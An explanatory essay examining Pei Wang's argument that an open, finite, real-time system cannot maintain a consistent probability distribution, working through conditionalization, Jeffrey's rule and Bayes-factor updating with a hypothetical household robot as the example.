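# Can a Consistent Probability Distribution Be Maintained by a System That Keeps Learning in Real Time?

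## What would it mean to keep a consistent distribution in an open system?

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how strongly a person or machine should believe things and how evidence should change the strength of those beliefs. Its adherents express the strength of a belief as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A reasoner who follows the theory exactly has one probability distribution over everything under consideration and updates it by one fixed rule whenever evidence arrives. Philosophers treat this as a standard of rational belief, statisticians use it to analyse data, and researchers in artificial intelligence have built reasoning systems on it.

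Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, has long argued that probability theory cannot serve a system that keeps learning in an unrestricted environment. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 2013), first presented at a conference in July 1993, claimed that the theory has no general rule for revising beliefs piece by piece. Judging that claim requires knowing what a distribution is, what makes one consistent, and what sort of system Wang has in mind.

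### A distribution over four possibilities

The statements "it is raining" and "the street is wet" can each be true or false, which gives four possible combinations. Combining the statements with "and", "or" and "not" produces further statements, such as "it is raining or the street is wet". Together, all these statements form the *proposition space*, the set to which the distribution assigns probabilities. If logically equivalent statements count as one, this space has sixteen members.

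The model leaves out many things, such as the wind, which is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that a possibility in such a model specifies only the features that matter in the context. For example, someone wondering who will be the next mayor of Vienna doesn't need separate possibilities for a left-handed and a right-handed mayor.

The numbers have to obey three axioms, which go back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. No statement gets a negative number. A logical truth gets 1. And if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. *Coherence* is the agreement of all of an agent's degrees of belief at one time with these axioms. Michael Titelbaum, who wrote the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg (2019), *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology*,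 gives a handy test that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap relied on. Write down the basic possibilities, give them non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and let every other statement have the total of the possibilities in which it is true. Any distribution built this way is coherent, and every coherent distribution has this form. Four numbers therefore settle all sixteen statements:

| Possibility | Before looking outside | After learning that the street is wet |
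|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet street | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Rain, dry street | 0.02 | 0 |
| No rain, wet street | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| No rain, dry street | 0.63 | 0 |

The figures are invented. The middle column is the *prior*, the distribution the agent holds before it sees the evidence. Adding rows gives 0.30 for rain, 0.35 for a wet street and 0.37 for "rain or a wet street". An agent that gave 0.30 to rain but 0.40 to "rain and a wet street" would be incoherent, because the total for rain includes the row for rain with a wet street and so can't be smaller than it.

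Coherence is a weak requirement, though. An agent could assign 0.97 to the second row and 0.01 to each of the others and still be coherent, while being badly wrong about streets. The prior has to come from somewhere else, and the usual sources Wang lists are statistical data, subjective estimates, and general principles such as the principle of indifference, under which an agent treats possibilities as equally probable when it has no evidence favouring any of them.

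The right-hand column comes from *conditional probability*, the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, gives the traditional definition, in which the probability of A given B is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero.

(Some Bayesians, he adds, prefer to start from conditional probabilities and define the ordinary ones in terms of them.) For rain given a wet street, the ratio is 0.28 / 0.35, or 0.80. The agent has learned nothing so far. It can calculate this number without looking outside because, as Wang insists, everything that goes into it is already in the prior.

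*Conditionalization* is the further step of replacing the probability of every statement with its earlier probability given E, when the agent learns E and nothing else. In the table, the agent learns that the street is wet, so the two rows with a dry street drop to zero. The remaining two rows add up to 0.35, so the agent divides each by 0.35 to bring the total back to 1. This changes 0.28 to 0.80 and 0.07 to 0.20, so the probability of rain rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Statisticians call the result the *posterior*.

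Bayes' theorem, which gives the approach its name, produces the same figure by a different calculation. The probability of a wet street given rain (0.28 / 0.30, or about 0.93) times the prior probability of rain (0.30), divided by the prior probability of a wet street (0.35), is again 0.80. This calculation is useful because people often have a better idea of how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true than of how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Critics of Bayesianism accept the theorem, which follows from the axioms and the ratio definition, but, as Titelbaum points out in Pettigrew and Weisberg, they dispute whether agents should change their beliefs by conditionalizing.

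### Consistency at one time and consistency over time

Both columns in the table are coherent. But suppose the agent had looked out, seen the wet street, and moved to 0.10 for rain and 0.90 for no rain. Those probabilities would also be coherent, but the update would be wrong, because a minute earlier the agent put the probability of rain at 0.80 given a wet street, and the wet street is all it has learned since.

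"Consistent" can cover two different demands. The first is coherence, which concerns the beliefs an agent holds at a single moment. A "consistent distribution" is one that is coherent in this sense. The second concerns how an agent's beliefs at one moment should relate to its beliefs at the next, and conditionalization is the standard Bayesian account of that relation. An agent can be coherent at every moment and still learn nothing, or learn the wrong things, if each distribution isn't properly related to the one before it.

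Bayesians want coherence because an agent without it can end up accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces this argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Bayesians want conditionalization for a similar reason. If a bookmaker knows that an agent will change its beliefs by some other rule, the bookmaker can offer it bets at different times that add up to a sure loss.

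A coherent agent that conditionalizes on evidence to which it gave a positive probability remains coherent. Conditionalizing on two pieces of evidence also gives the same result whether the agent takes them in either order or both at once. Titelbaum sets out both facts in Pettigrew and Weisberg, and they make conditionalization very attractive for a learning system. The posterior from one update can serve as the prior for the next, and the agent can discard each observation after updating on it because the new distribution already holds everything that later conditionalizing will need.

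That works when the evidence is a proposition already in the agent's space, has a prior probability above zero, and is learned with certainty. "The street is wet" met all three conditions. But the two struck-out rows now have probability zero, and rescaling cannot raise a zero. If the street only looked wet because of lamplight on smooth asphalt, the agent cannot get back to a dry street by conditionalizing. How much this matters depends on what the agent is likely to encounter.

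### Finite, real-time and open

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, which means that the system is finite, works in real time, and is open. *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic* (Wang, 1994), which lays out the logic of his reasoning system, NARS, already includes all three conditions. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) gives the fullest version.

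A *finite* system has a roughly constant memory capacity and processing speed. Every machine ever built meets this condition, and Wang admits that it looks trivial, but he directs it at theories. According to his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, theoretical models such as the Turing machine tend either to ignore the limit or to take "finite" to mean as large as the problem needs. A finite system in his sense must also manage its own limited resources. When someone saves a file to a full disk, that person decides what to delete, and Wang wants the system to make such decisions itself.

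A system works in *real time* if new evidence and new questions can arrive at any moment, even while it is busy with earlier ones, and every answer has a time limit. The limit may be a fixed deadline or just pressure to answer as soon as possible. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) add in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* that a solution may become less useful as time passes, so a correct answer can come too late to be of any use. An ordinary algorithm does not work this way. If it needs three seconds to solve a problem, it has no answer after two seconds and no better answer after seven.

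An *open* system sets no limit in advance on the content of the evidence and questions it may receive. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, concludes that nobody can assume new knowledge will agree with old knowledge, or that the answers to future questions will follow from what the system already knows. The 2019 paper adds that a system should still deal reasonably with evidence that contradicts its beliefs.

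This definition is much stronger than what he wrote in 1993, when an open system was simply one that "constantly accepts new knowledge from its environment". A Bayesian system can easily meet that earlier description by conditionalizing on one true statement after another from a fixed space. The later definition matters here because it is harder for a Bayesian system to meet.

Even under the later definition, evidence may have any content but must come in a form the system can read, which for NARS means sentences of a fixed formal language. A Bayesian might reply that the proposition space could then contain every sentence of that language, so that nothing readable would fall outside it. This reply has some force against openness alone, but it looks much weaker once the system must also be finite. A language rich enough to be interesting has no longest sentence, and the distribution over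 all of its sentences would have to fit into a fixed memory and give answers by a deadline. Wang puts openness, finite capacity and real-time operation together in the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, and the difficulty does seem to lie in the combination. The assumption describes the system's situation as a whole, so the system may still have ample knowledge and time for simple tasks.

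Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter objected to including such resource limits in the definition of intelligence. In a reply quoted in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, they called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong", because an unbelievably powerful machine would hardly be unintelligent for having resources to spare. This dispute is about the meaning of the word "intelligence", and many agents face the three conditions whether or not we call them intelligent.

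### A household robot

A hypothetical robot has just arrived in a family's house to carry things, clean the floors and bring in the washing when it rains. It is a *bounded agent*, which means it has a fixed, limited memory and computing speed and must act before it has finished reasoning. Its manufacturer has given it a prior drawn from data on other homes, so it starts with sensible probabilities for statements such as "the kitchen is next to the dining room" and "wheels slip on wet tiles". Its proposition space also includes rain and the wet street, with the numbers in the table.

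It has to learn about the rooms, its own sensors, and objects it has never seen. In the rooms, it must learn the layout and which doors people usually leave shut. Its sensors are not equally reliable. The moisture sensor under its base has twice registered polished tiles as wet, and the camera does poorly in dim light. This family also keeps a tortoise, which the manufacturer did not anticipate, so the proposition space has no statement about tortoises.

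On Friday evening the robot is carrying a tray of glasses towards the hall. Its moisture sensor indicates that the tiles ahead are wet, but they look dry in the camera image. A low brown object has just appeared and is moving slowly across the doorway. The robot has half a second to brake or keep going. Its memory holds only a few hours of camera images, so it can no longer check what the hall looked like on Monday, although Monday's images helped shape its current probabilities.

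Whether the robot can keep a consistent distribution through evenings like this one depends on three questions. The first is whether any rule can take the current distribution and a single new report, whatever its content, and return a coherent distribution that gives the old and new evidence their due weight. The second is whether the robot can follow such a rule without the raw data, now that Monday's images are gone. The third is whether it can do so before the tray reaches the tiles.

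## What is the argument that probability theory cannot support piecemeal revision?

Wang argues that no rule can always combine the current distribution with a new report and give old and new evidence their due weight. He first made this argument in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a 1993 conference paper. He repeated it in *The limitation of Bayesianism* (Wang, 2004), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and in *Rigid Flexibility* (Wang, 2006), a book about NARS that added a point about the resources required. In 2013 he gave a talk on the subject, *Issues in Applying Probability Theory to AGI*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can work in any domain. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2013) lists it in a workshop called "Probability Theory or Not?", directly after a talk by Ben Goertzel billed as a derivation of probability theory from assumptions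 of approximate consistency.

Wang makes the claim more broadly in some places than in others. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, an annotated list of his publications, he summarises the 2004 article as "Bayesianism has no general rule to revise beliefs". In summarising the 2013 paper, he claims more broadly that probability theory as a whole fails to provide a foundation for AGI. He is more careful in *Rigid Flexibility*, where he restricts his conclusion to the form of Bayesianism most influential in AI, in which a system has one distribution over a proposition space and learns mainly by conditionalizing. He allows that some other kind of probability theory might solve the problem, although he had not seen one that did. His argument supports no more than this narrower claim.

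### Explicit and implicit conditions

Someone has to choose a Bayesian system's prior before the system can learn anything. Wang calls the background knowledge and general principles behind that choice the *implicit condition* of the distribution, because the distribution does not record them. The household robot's manufacturer might have studied forty years of weather records before setting the probability of rain at 0.30, but the robot has only the 0.30. An *explicit condition* is a statement inside the proposition space on which the system can condition, such as "the street is wet" in the probability of rain given a wet street.

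In Wang's example, a system's proposition space contains "Birds can fly" but no statement that mentions a bird called Tweety. A designer who knows that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly can take account of this when choosing the prior, perhaps by giving "Birds can fly" a slightly lower probability. If the designer learns about Tweety a day after starting the system, the fact is just as relevant to "Birds can fly", but conditionalization cannot incorporate it because the space has no statement about Tweety to condition on.

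Wang does not deny that Bayes' theorem can serve as a rule for changing beliefs. When a system learns that A is true and conditionalizes on it, A joins the implicit condition behind the new distribution. Wang gives three preconditions for this step:

1. A is simply true or false. The system cannot learn "A, with probability 0.7" in this way.
2. A lies in the proposition space. Otherwise it has no probability.
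3. A has a prior probability above zero. Otherwise conditionalizing would mean dividing by zero.

Bayesians themselves accept that conditioning has limits of this kind. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, shows that conditioning is correct only if the agent now fully believes the evidence and the evidence is as relevant to every other statement as it was before. Wang does not list the second requirement. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, calls conditioning "rigid" because it imposes both requirements, and he develops a more flexible rule for cases in which an agent learns that a statement is true and also changes its view of what makes the statement true.

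The background knowledge behind a prior need not meet any of the three preconditions. The manufacturer may know that families leave the kitchen door shut on about nine nights in ten, which is a statistic and not a true-or-false statement about this door tonight. It may know about a particular house in Leeds that isn't represented in the robot's space, just as a designer may know about Tweety. It may also have two sources that disagree, one giving a statement probability zero and the other a positive probability. All of this can influence the prior, but if the same information reaches the robot a week later, the robot can't conditionalize on it.

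This matters if we expect a system to be able to learn, once it is running, anything its designers could have built in. Wang calls that expectation reasonable, though he also grants that every information-processing system restricts what it can accept. The expectation is a design requirement, not a mathematical one. A machine that sorts parcels by weight can do without it, but an open system can't easily do so because its evidence may have any content.

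Wang thinks that notation has helped hide the problem. Bayesian authors often write P(A | K), where K stands for background knowledge. If K is a statement in the proposition space, this is an ordinary conditional probability. But if K stands for forty years of weather records plus the manufacturer's judgement, it isn't in the space, and the formula only looks like a conditional probability. Readers may then think the system could have learned K by conditionalizing. Wang finds this notation in the work of Peter Cheeseman and Judea Pearl, two prominent advocates of probability in AI.

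A Bayesian could try to put K into a larger proposition space, with an earlier prior that does not depend on K. Wang replies that if all background knowledge had to meet the three preconditions, the prior would consist entirely of zeros and ones, and the system could learn nothing more. He is right that true-or-false facts don't produce a number like 0.30 by themselves. Some principle has to turn them into probabilities, and this principle isn't a statement in the space. But his reply does not show that most of K must remain implicit. A larger space could include the weather records as statements and leave only the earlier prior implicit. Something always remains implicit, but it may be much less than the background knowledge of an ordinary prior.

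### How much can a finite system learn?

Wang also claims that a system with a finite proposition space can learn only a finite number of things by conditionalizing. Once it has learned A, neither A nor "not A" can be new knowledge again. Statements come in such pairs, so the system can learn fewer than half of the statements in the space.

This is true, and a more careful count gives a much lower limit. With n yes/no statements there are 2^n *possible worlds*, or complete combinations of answers, like the four rows in the weather table. Conditionalizing changes the distribution only if it lowers the probability of at least one world from a positive value to zero. That world's probability then stays at zero, and at least one world must keep a positive probability, so conditionalizing can change the distribution at most 2^n − 1 times. For the two statements about the weather, the limit is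 3, while Wang's count gives 7. For twenty statements it is 1,048,575, while Wang's figure has more than 300,000 digits.

A system only gets this far if each report carries almost no information, ruling out just one combination out of about a million. At one such report per second, the robot would run out of combinations after twelve days. Ordinary reports rule out far more. If the robot learns whether each of its twenty statements is true, one at a time, it finishes after twenty reports. By then it knows everything its space can express, so having nothing left to learn is hardly a defect.

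Repeated observations are harder to handle. A hundred readings from the moisture sensor can show how reliable the sensor is, but to conditionalize on each reading, the robot needs a separate statement for it, and all of these statements have to be in the space before the readings arrive. Each additional yes/no statement doubles the number of possible worlds, so the robot would have trouble storing the distribution long before it had learned everything it could.

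Wang's count also does not apply to infinite spaces, which Bayesians use routinely, or to rules for uncertain evidence that never reduce a world's probability to zero. The finite limit therefore adds little to his case. The precondition that evidence must have a place in the space before it arrives matters much more.

### Updating and revision

A Bayesian can get around the first precondition with Jeffrey's rule, which lets an agent adopt any new probability for a statement and then adjusts the others to fit. Wang still objects that the agent's previous probability for that statement has no influence on the new one. If the robot gave 0.9 to "the kitchen door is shut" and the new input is 0.3, the new probability is 0.3, regardless of how much evidence supported the 0.9.

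Wang calls this *updating*, in which the newest input alone determines the probability of the statement it concerns. In *revision*, the system combines old and new evidence about the same statement according to their weight. Updating is often appropriate. If somebody has just opened the door, the robot should abandon its earlier estimate. But Wang thinks that when two sources disagree about something that hasn't changed, one should seldom completely override the other.

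He illustrates revision with NARS, which gives each belief a *frequency*, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a *confidence*, which rises with the amount of evidence. A user tells the system that doves are birds and that about 90% of doves fly, and the system concludes tentatively that about 90% of birds fly. The user then says the same about swans. The frequency stays at 0.9, but the confidence rises from 0.288 to 0.447 because two kinds of bird now support the conclusion. The user then says that penguins are birds and that none of them fly. Updating would reduce the frequency to zero. NARS instead gives doves and swans together twice the weight of penguins, so the new frequency is (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 0.6. The confidence rises again, to 0.548, although the new evidence conflicts with the old. The system would have reached the same result if it had heard about the penguins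 first.

Can a system do this with only a probability distribution? Imagine two robots whose proposition spaces contain only the statement "the study door is shut at night" and its negation. Both give the statement a probability of 0.5. The first robot's manufacturer had no evidence and used the principle of indifference. The second robot's manufacturer had records of 1,000 nights in the same house, and the door was shut on 500 of them. Both robots are then told that the door was shut on nine of ten further nights. The second robot should barely change its probability. If it pools the records, it gets 509 out of 1,010, or about 0.504. The first robot should raise its probability much further towards 0.9.

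The two robots have identical distributions and receive identical reports, so any rule that uses only the distribution and the report must give both the same answer, which will be wrong for at least one of them. This is the central step in Wang's argument. Different bodies of background knowledge can produce the same distribution, so nobody can infer the knowledge from the distribution alone. Wang adds that the relation between the old and new evidence matters. If the ten nights were among the 1,000 already counted, the second robot shouldn't change its distribution at all.

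The example depends on the tiny proposition space. In a larger space, the robots could give the same probability to a shut door tonight but disagree about how much one shut night should raise the probability of another, so the distribution could reflect how much evidence it was based on. Wang's conclusion is strongest when we treat a belief as a single number. In *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Wang (2001) explains that a system open to new evidence has a second kind of uncertainty, because future evidence may change its present estimates. He measures this uncertainty by the amount of evidence available.

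Cheeseman had argued that a standard deviation, a measure of spread, could already capture how much an expectation might change. Wang replied that if a test gives the same result n times, the standard deviation of the results is zero whatever n is, although our confidence that the next result will be the same should grow with n. This is true of the spread among the results, but a Bayesian can also put a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown long-run frequency, and this distribution narrows as the number of tests increases. Wang's example therefore does not rule out every standard deviation as a measure of confidence.

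Wang's reply to Pearl is stronger. Pearl measured confidence in a belief by how little it would vary as more facts came in. Wang accepts the general idea but objects that Pearl's measure covers only facts the system could condition on, and leaves out ignorance about the background knowledge that produced the distribution.

*Rigid Flexibility* also contains a weaker argument. Wang holds that revision should produce a compromise between conflicting opinions, and he points out that the probability of a hypothesis given two pieces of evidence need not lie between its probabilities given each piece separately. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to "the tiles are wet". The moisture sensor's report alone would raise this to 0.8, and the camera's report alone would raise it to 0.7. If the two instruments make their errors independently, both reports together raise it to about 0.90. This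 result is higher than either individual value, which is sensible because two independent reports in favour of a hypothesis support it more strongly than one does. A compromise makes sense when two sources estimate the same frequency, such as the proportion of nights on which the door is shut, but it is not a general test of whether an agent has combined its evidence properly.

### The cost of starting again

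Probability theory allows a system without a revision rule to combine all its old evidence with the new evidence and construct a new distribution. Wang's objection in the 1993 paper is about missing information, and the paper does not argue that a system would lack the resources to do this.

In *Rigid Flexibility*, Wang includes limited resources among his reasons for developing NARS outside probability theory. A system with insufficient resources, he writes, usually can't consider all the relevant evidence, even when it is already in memory. Nor can the system reconsider every judgement to which new evidence is relevant. NARS therefore changes only some of the related beliefs, and Wang accepts that its beliefs may be inconsistent.

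Wang returned to the problem nearly two decades later on a NARS mailing list. Michaud (2025), in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates*, asked him whether he had tried to develop a mathematical framework for it outside NARS. Wang replied that he saw no alternative to "giving up a consistent distribution function" and letting each belief have its own evidence and degree of support. He added that when the set of possible outcomes grows, the system has to redefine its distribution because it cannot simply extend the old one.

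These passages suggest a dilemma. When the system learns something that conditionalization can't handle, it must either revise its distribution piece by piece using a general rule or rebuild the distribution from the raw data. No such rule is available, and rebuilding would take too many resources. This is a reconstruction, since Wang argues for the two halves in different places and the need to return to the raw data is an inference from them.

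His point about the amount of computation is also broader than the dilemma requires. It applies to every new judgement, even one that meets all three preconditions, because learning a single fact can change the probability of almost everything else in the space. If he is right, a bounded agent would struggle even with a perfect revision rule. But if rebuilding took little computation, a system that kept its data would hardly need a revision rule.

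Wang grants that the Bayesian approach may be better than NARS wherever a system can ignore both the amount of computation required and the need to revise its background knowledge. In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, he says the approach suits domains where background knowledge will never need to change, and domains where new knowledge can always completely replace old knowledge when they conflict. He considers both kinds of domain exceptional in AI. Many practical systems do seem to work in the first kind, such as a program that estimates the failure rate of one type of pump, but a robot that moves in with a family does not.

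### The argument step by step

The whole argument then runs as follows.

1. An open system must be able to take in, at any time, any knowledge that could have shaped its prior.
2. A Bayesian system has one distribution over a fixed proposition space and learns only by conditionalizing.
3. It can conditionalize only on evidence that is simply true or false, lies in the space and has a prior probability above zero.
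4. Knowledge that could have shaped the prior need not meet these preconditions.
5. So the system cannot take in everything it must by conditionalizing (from 1 to 4).
6. Any other piecemeal rule would have to weigh new knowledge against the evidence behind the current distribution, and the distribution does not contain enough information about that evidence.
7. So the system has no general rule for piecemeal revision (from 5 and 6).
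8. Without such a rule, it can keep a consistent distribution that gives all the evidence its due weight only by rebuilding the distribution from the raw data.
9. A finite system that works in real time cannot afford to do this whenever it needs to.

**Conclusion:** An open, finite system that works in real time cannot keep a consistent distribution that gives all its evidence due weight (from 7 to 9).

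The words "due weight" are necessary because a robot could stay coherent forever by ignoring every awkward report. Steps 1 to 7 come from the 1993 paper and step 9 from *Rigid Flexibility*. Step 8 is a reconstructed link between them.

Bayesians have replies to most of the premises, including the requirement that evidence have a positive prior probability. Wang acknowledges in *Rigid Flexibility* that de Finetti's definition of conditional probability lets an agent condition on a statement with probability zero. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) proposes another solution, a rule that conditionalizes as usual when the evidence has a positive probability. Otherwise, the rule moves the probability of the worlds where the evidence is false to the closest worlds where it is true.

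A different reply drops the assumption that the proposition space is fixed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) defines "extended Bayesianism", an update rule for an agent that comes to distinguish possibilities it did not distinguish before. If the agent's proposition space stays the same, the rule is equivalent to ordinary conditionalization.

| Bayesian reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Designers can decide in advance what a system needs to learn | 1 |
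| Bayesians can use other rules, such as Jeffrey's rule, and can enlarge the space | 2 |
| An agent can condition on evidence with probability zero | 3 |
| The space can include a statement that a source made a certain report, so background knowledge can become explicit | 4 |
| The distribution can reflect the amount of evidence if the space is rich enough | 6 |
| A short summary can sometimes replace the raw data | 8 |
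| Good algorithms can rebuild or approximate the distribution in time | 9 |

Some of these replies answer only part of the argument. Jeffrey's rule removes the requirement that evidence be true or false, but the evidence must still be represented in the probability space, and the newest input still overrides the old opinion. Conditioning on statements with probability zero doesn't help a robot that has no statement about tortoises. Someone who attacks the preconditions therefore has to deal with all three and then explain how the system weighs old evidence against new. A Bayesian who can show that a short summary can always replace the raw data, or that the system always has the resources to rebuild, needs no other reply.

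## Can uncertain and conflicting reports be combined by Bayesian means?

Uncertain evidence can still change what an agent ought to believe. Jeffrey borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, in which a listener hears a recording of Shakespeare. She knows beforehand that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, she gives Gielgud about 0.9. Something definite in the sound persuaded her, but she couldn't put it into a sentence, and wouldn't recognise the sentence if somebody else wrote it down. Her change of mind is reasonable even though she has nothing to conditionalize on.

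### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability as its starting point. If experience moves the probability of A to m, every other statement x gets the probability

new P(x) = m × P(x | A) + (1 − m) × P(x | not A).

This is a weighted average of the probabilities x would have if the agent learned for certain that A was true or that A was false. In the weather table, rain has a probability of 0.80 given a wet street and about 0.03 given a dry one. Suppose the household robot glances through a dark window and raises its probability that the street is wet from 0.35 to 0.9. The probability of rain is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.72. No row of the table falls to zero, so the robot can still change its mind if the shine turns out to be lamplight on smooth asphalt.

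The rule is correct only if the experience doesn't change the two conditional probabilities, a requirement Jeffrey calls rigidity. Hearing the voice changes the listener's opinion about who is reading and so, indirectly, her opinion about whether the reader loved Vivien Leigh, but it doesn't change her opinion about whether Olivier loved Leigh. But if the robot also saw people with umbrellas through the window, rain would become more probable whether or not the street was wet, and the rule would give the wrong answer.

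A second report causes more trouble, because the result then depends on the order of the reports. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to "the tiles are wet". It moves to 0.8 after a reading from its moisture sensor, then to 0.6 after an image from its camera, which does poorly in this light. If the camera image had come first, the robot would have ended at 0.8. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes the second piece of evidence in a similar case as overwriting the first. This is what Wang means by updating, and it accurately describes Jeffrey's rule.

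This dependence on order may not be a fault. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* recounts Carnap's point, made in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, that the new probability depends on all of the agent's evidence, old and new, and so can't represent what the latest experience alone taught. An agent that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 has received weak evidence that the tiles are wet, while one that moves from 0.8 to 0.6 has received evidence that they are dry. The two sequences therefore contain different evidence, and nobody should expect them to produce the same final probabilities. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) likewise attributes the dependence on order to the fact that uncertain evidence of this kind has meaning only relative to the agent's current beliefs.

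Jeffrey's rule therefore suits an input that already takes the old evidence into account. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests using it for correction, and using Pearl's rule for improvement, where new information adds to the old. If a technician who has studied the robot's logs tells it to give the wet tiles a probability of 0.6, it should do so whatever it believed before. An estimate from the camera alone leaves out the old evidence, so the robot should combine it with its earlier belief.

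### Multiplying the odds

Pearl's rule is easiest to follow in terms of *odds*, the probability of a statement divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The *Bayes factor* of a piece of evidence is the number by which it multiplies the odds. It equals the probability of the evidence if the statement is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the statement is false. If the moisture sensor gives a signal on 80% of wet tiles and 20% of dry ones, the signal has a Bayes factor of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If 60% of wet tiles and 40% of dry tiles look wet in the camera image, a wet-looking image has a factor of 1.5.

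Starting from even odds, the sensor alone raises the robot's probability to 0.8, and the camera alone raises it to 0.6. Together they raise the odds to 1 × 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.857. The order of the reports doesn't matter because multiplication gives the same result either way. Conflicting reports are combined in the same way. If the tiles look dry in the image, the camera's factor is 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds, and the two reports together give odds of about 2.67 to 1, a probability of 0.73.

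| Method | Sensor first | Camera first |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule, one report at a time | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Jeffrey's rule, equal mixture of both reports | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bayes factors | 0.857 | 0.857 |

*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* mentions the mixture as a possible remedy for the overwriting, but the agent must then take in both reports together. According to *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024), Jeffrey's and Pearl's approaches to multiple pieces of evidence differ over whether to assume independence. Multiplying the factors is right if the instruments err independently, so that once we know whether the tiles are wet, one report doesn't help us predict the other. In that case 0.7 is too low, since the sensor alone justified 0.8 and the camera also favoured wet tiles.

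Pearl fits such reports into a distribution using *virtual evidence*. The agent adds a statement V to its proposition space, meaning roughly "this report arrived", and conditionalizes on V. It can be certain of V even when the report is unreliable. It doesn't have to describe the report in detail, because only V's Bayes factor matters. The listener could treat Gielgud's voice as a V with a factor of 9. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues more generally that learning by Jeffrey's rule is a special case of ordinary Bayesian learning, if the agent can condition on a richer set of propositions than those whose probabilities it wants to change.

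*MoBayes* (2026) describes a system for clinical conversations that uses virtual evidence. A patient who says "I think I had a fever" gives weaker evidence than a thermometer, so the system attaches a weight between 0 and 1 to each answer. It assumes that a patient who had a fever would certainly give that answer, and that a patient who didn't would give it with a probability of 1 minus the weight. "Maybe" and "I think so" get a weight of 0.5, so either answer doubles the odds of a fever. A clear answer gets a weight of 1, which makes the calculation ordinary conditionalizing.

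### Is this only updating?

Wang addressed this method in one sentence in 1993. He concluded that systems using likelihood ratios, which are Bayes factors of the kind just described, also merely update, because they too end up conditionalizing on a virtual statement. His definition of updating doesn't support this conclusion. A camera image with a factor of 1.5 raises the robot's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.857, or from 0.1 to 0.143, so the result depends on the old probability each time. Only the virtual statement, V, reaches the same probability regardless of the old one, and the robot doesn't need V's probability for its own sake.

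Wang's verdict fits a different proposal, which he found in the work of Cheeseman and Nils Nilsson. In that proposal, the designer stipulates the probability of A given V, and the result is the same as with Jeffrey's rule. Wang appears to have extended the verdict to a method that works differently.

He might reply that odds still don't show how much evidence lies behind the old opinion, but they are all a robot needs to keep when the question concerns a single fact and the reports are independent. Suppose the two robots from the study-door example, only one of which has records, each get a dim view of the door tonight, with a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of "shut". Both should move from 0.5 to 0.8. The records help to predict tonight's door, but they don't make a sighting of it any less informative.

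A weaker form of Wang's objection still holds. In his 1993 notation, evidence arrives as a statement with a number attached, such as "the tiles are wet, 0.6". This doesn't determine a Bayes factor, because the factor also depends on the sender's prior probability. If the prior was 0.5, the factor is 1.5. If it was 0.3, the factor is 3.5, and if it was 0.8, the factor is 0.375, which counts against wet tiles. A system that doesn't know the sender's prior can't tell which factor to use, so the sender has to supply either the prior or the factor.

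### When does the order matter?

In the more general case, two reports concern different questions, such as whether the tiles are wet and whether the window is open. Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that two Jeffrey shifts give the same result in either order exactly when neither, applied first, changes the probabilities that the other resets. They called this condition Jeffrey independence. Shifts on related questions often don't meet it. Here, evidence that the window is open makes wet tiles more probable, so the order matters.

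In 1978 Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule to take numbers built from Bayes factors as input instead of new probabilities. In this form, two shifts give the same result in either order if each report has the same factors wherever it comes in the sequence. Wagner, in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), showed that this condition is also necessary, given a mild requirement about which combinations of answers have a positive probability. He thought the dependence on order had caused "much unjustified concern".

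The factors have to be ratios of odds. Jeffrey at first proposed the simpler ratio of the new probability to the old, but Wagner records that this doesn't work. A shift from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the probability by 1.6, and multiplying a prior of 0.7 by 1.6 gives 1.12, which isn't a probability. The same shift multiplies the odds by 4. Odds have no upper limit, so multiplying the odds of the 0.7 prior by 4 gives a valid probability, about 0.90.

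Daniel Garber raised a harder problem in 1980. Field had taken his numbers to represent the effect of a sensory stimulus, and a stimulus can be repeated. If every glance at the dim tiles has a Bayes factor of 1.5, ten glances turn even odds into about 58 to 1, although the agent learns hardly more from ten glances at the same tiles in the same light than from one. Wagner responds by dropping Field's physical interpretation and letting the factor represent what the agent learns, so a second glance that adds no information has a factor of 1.

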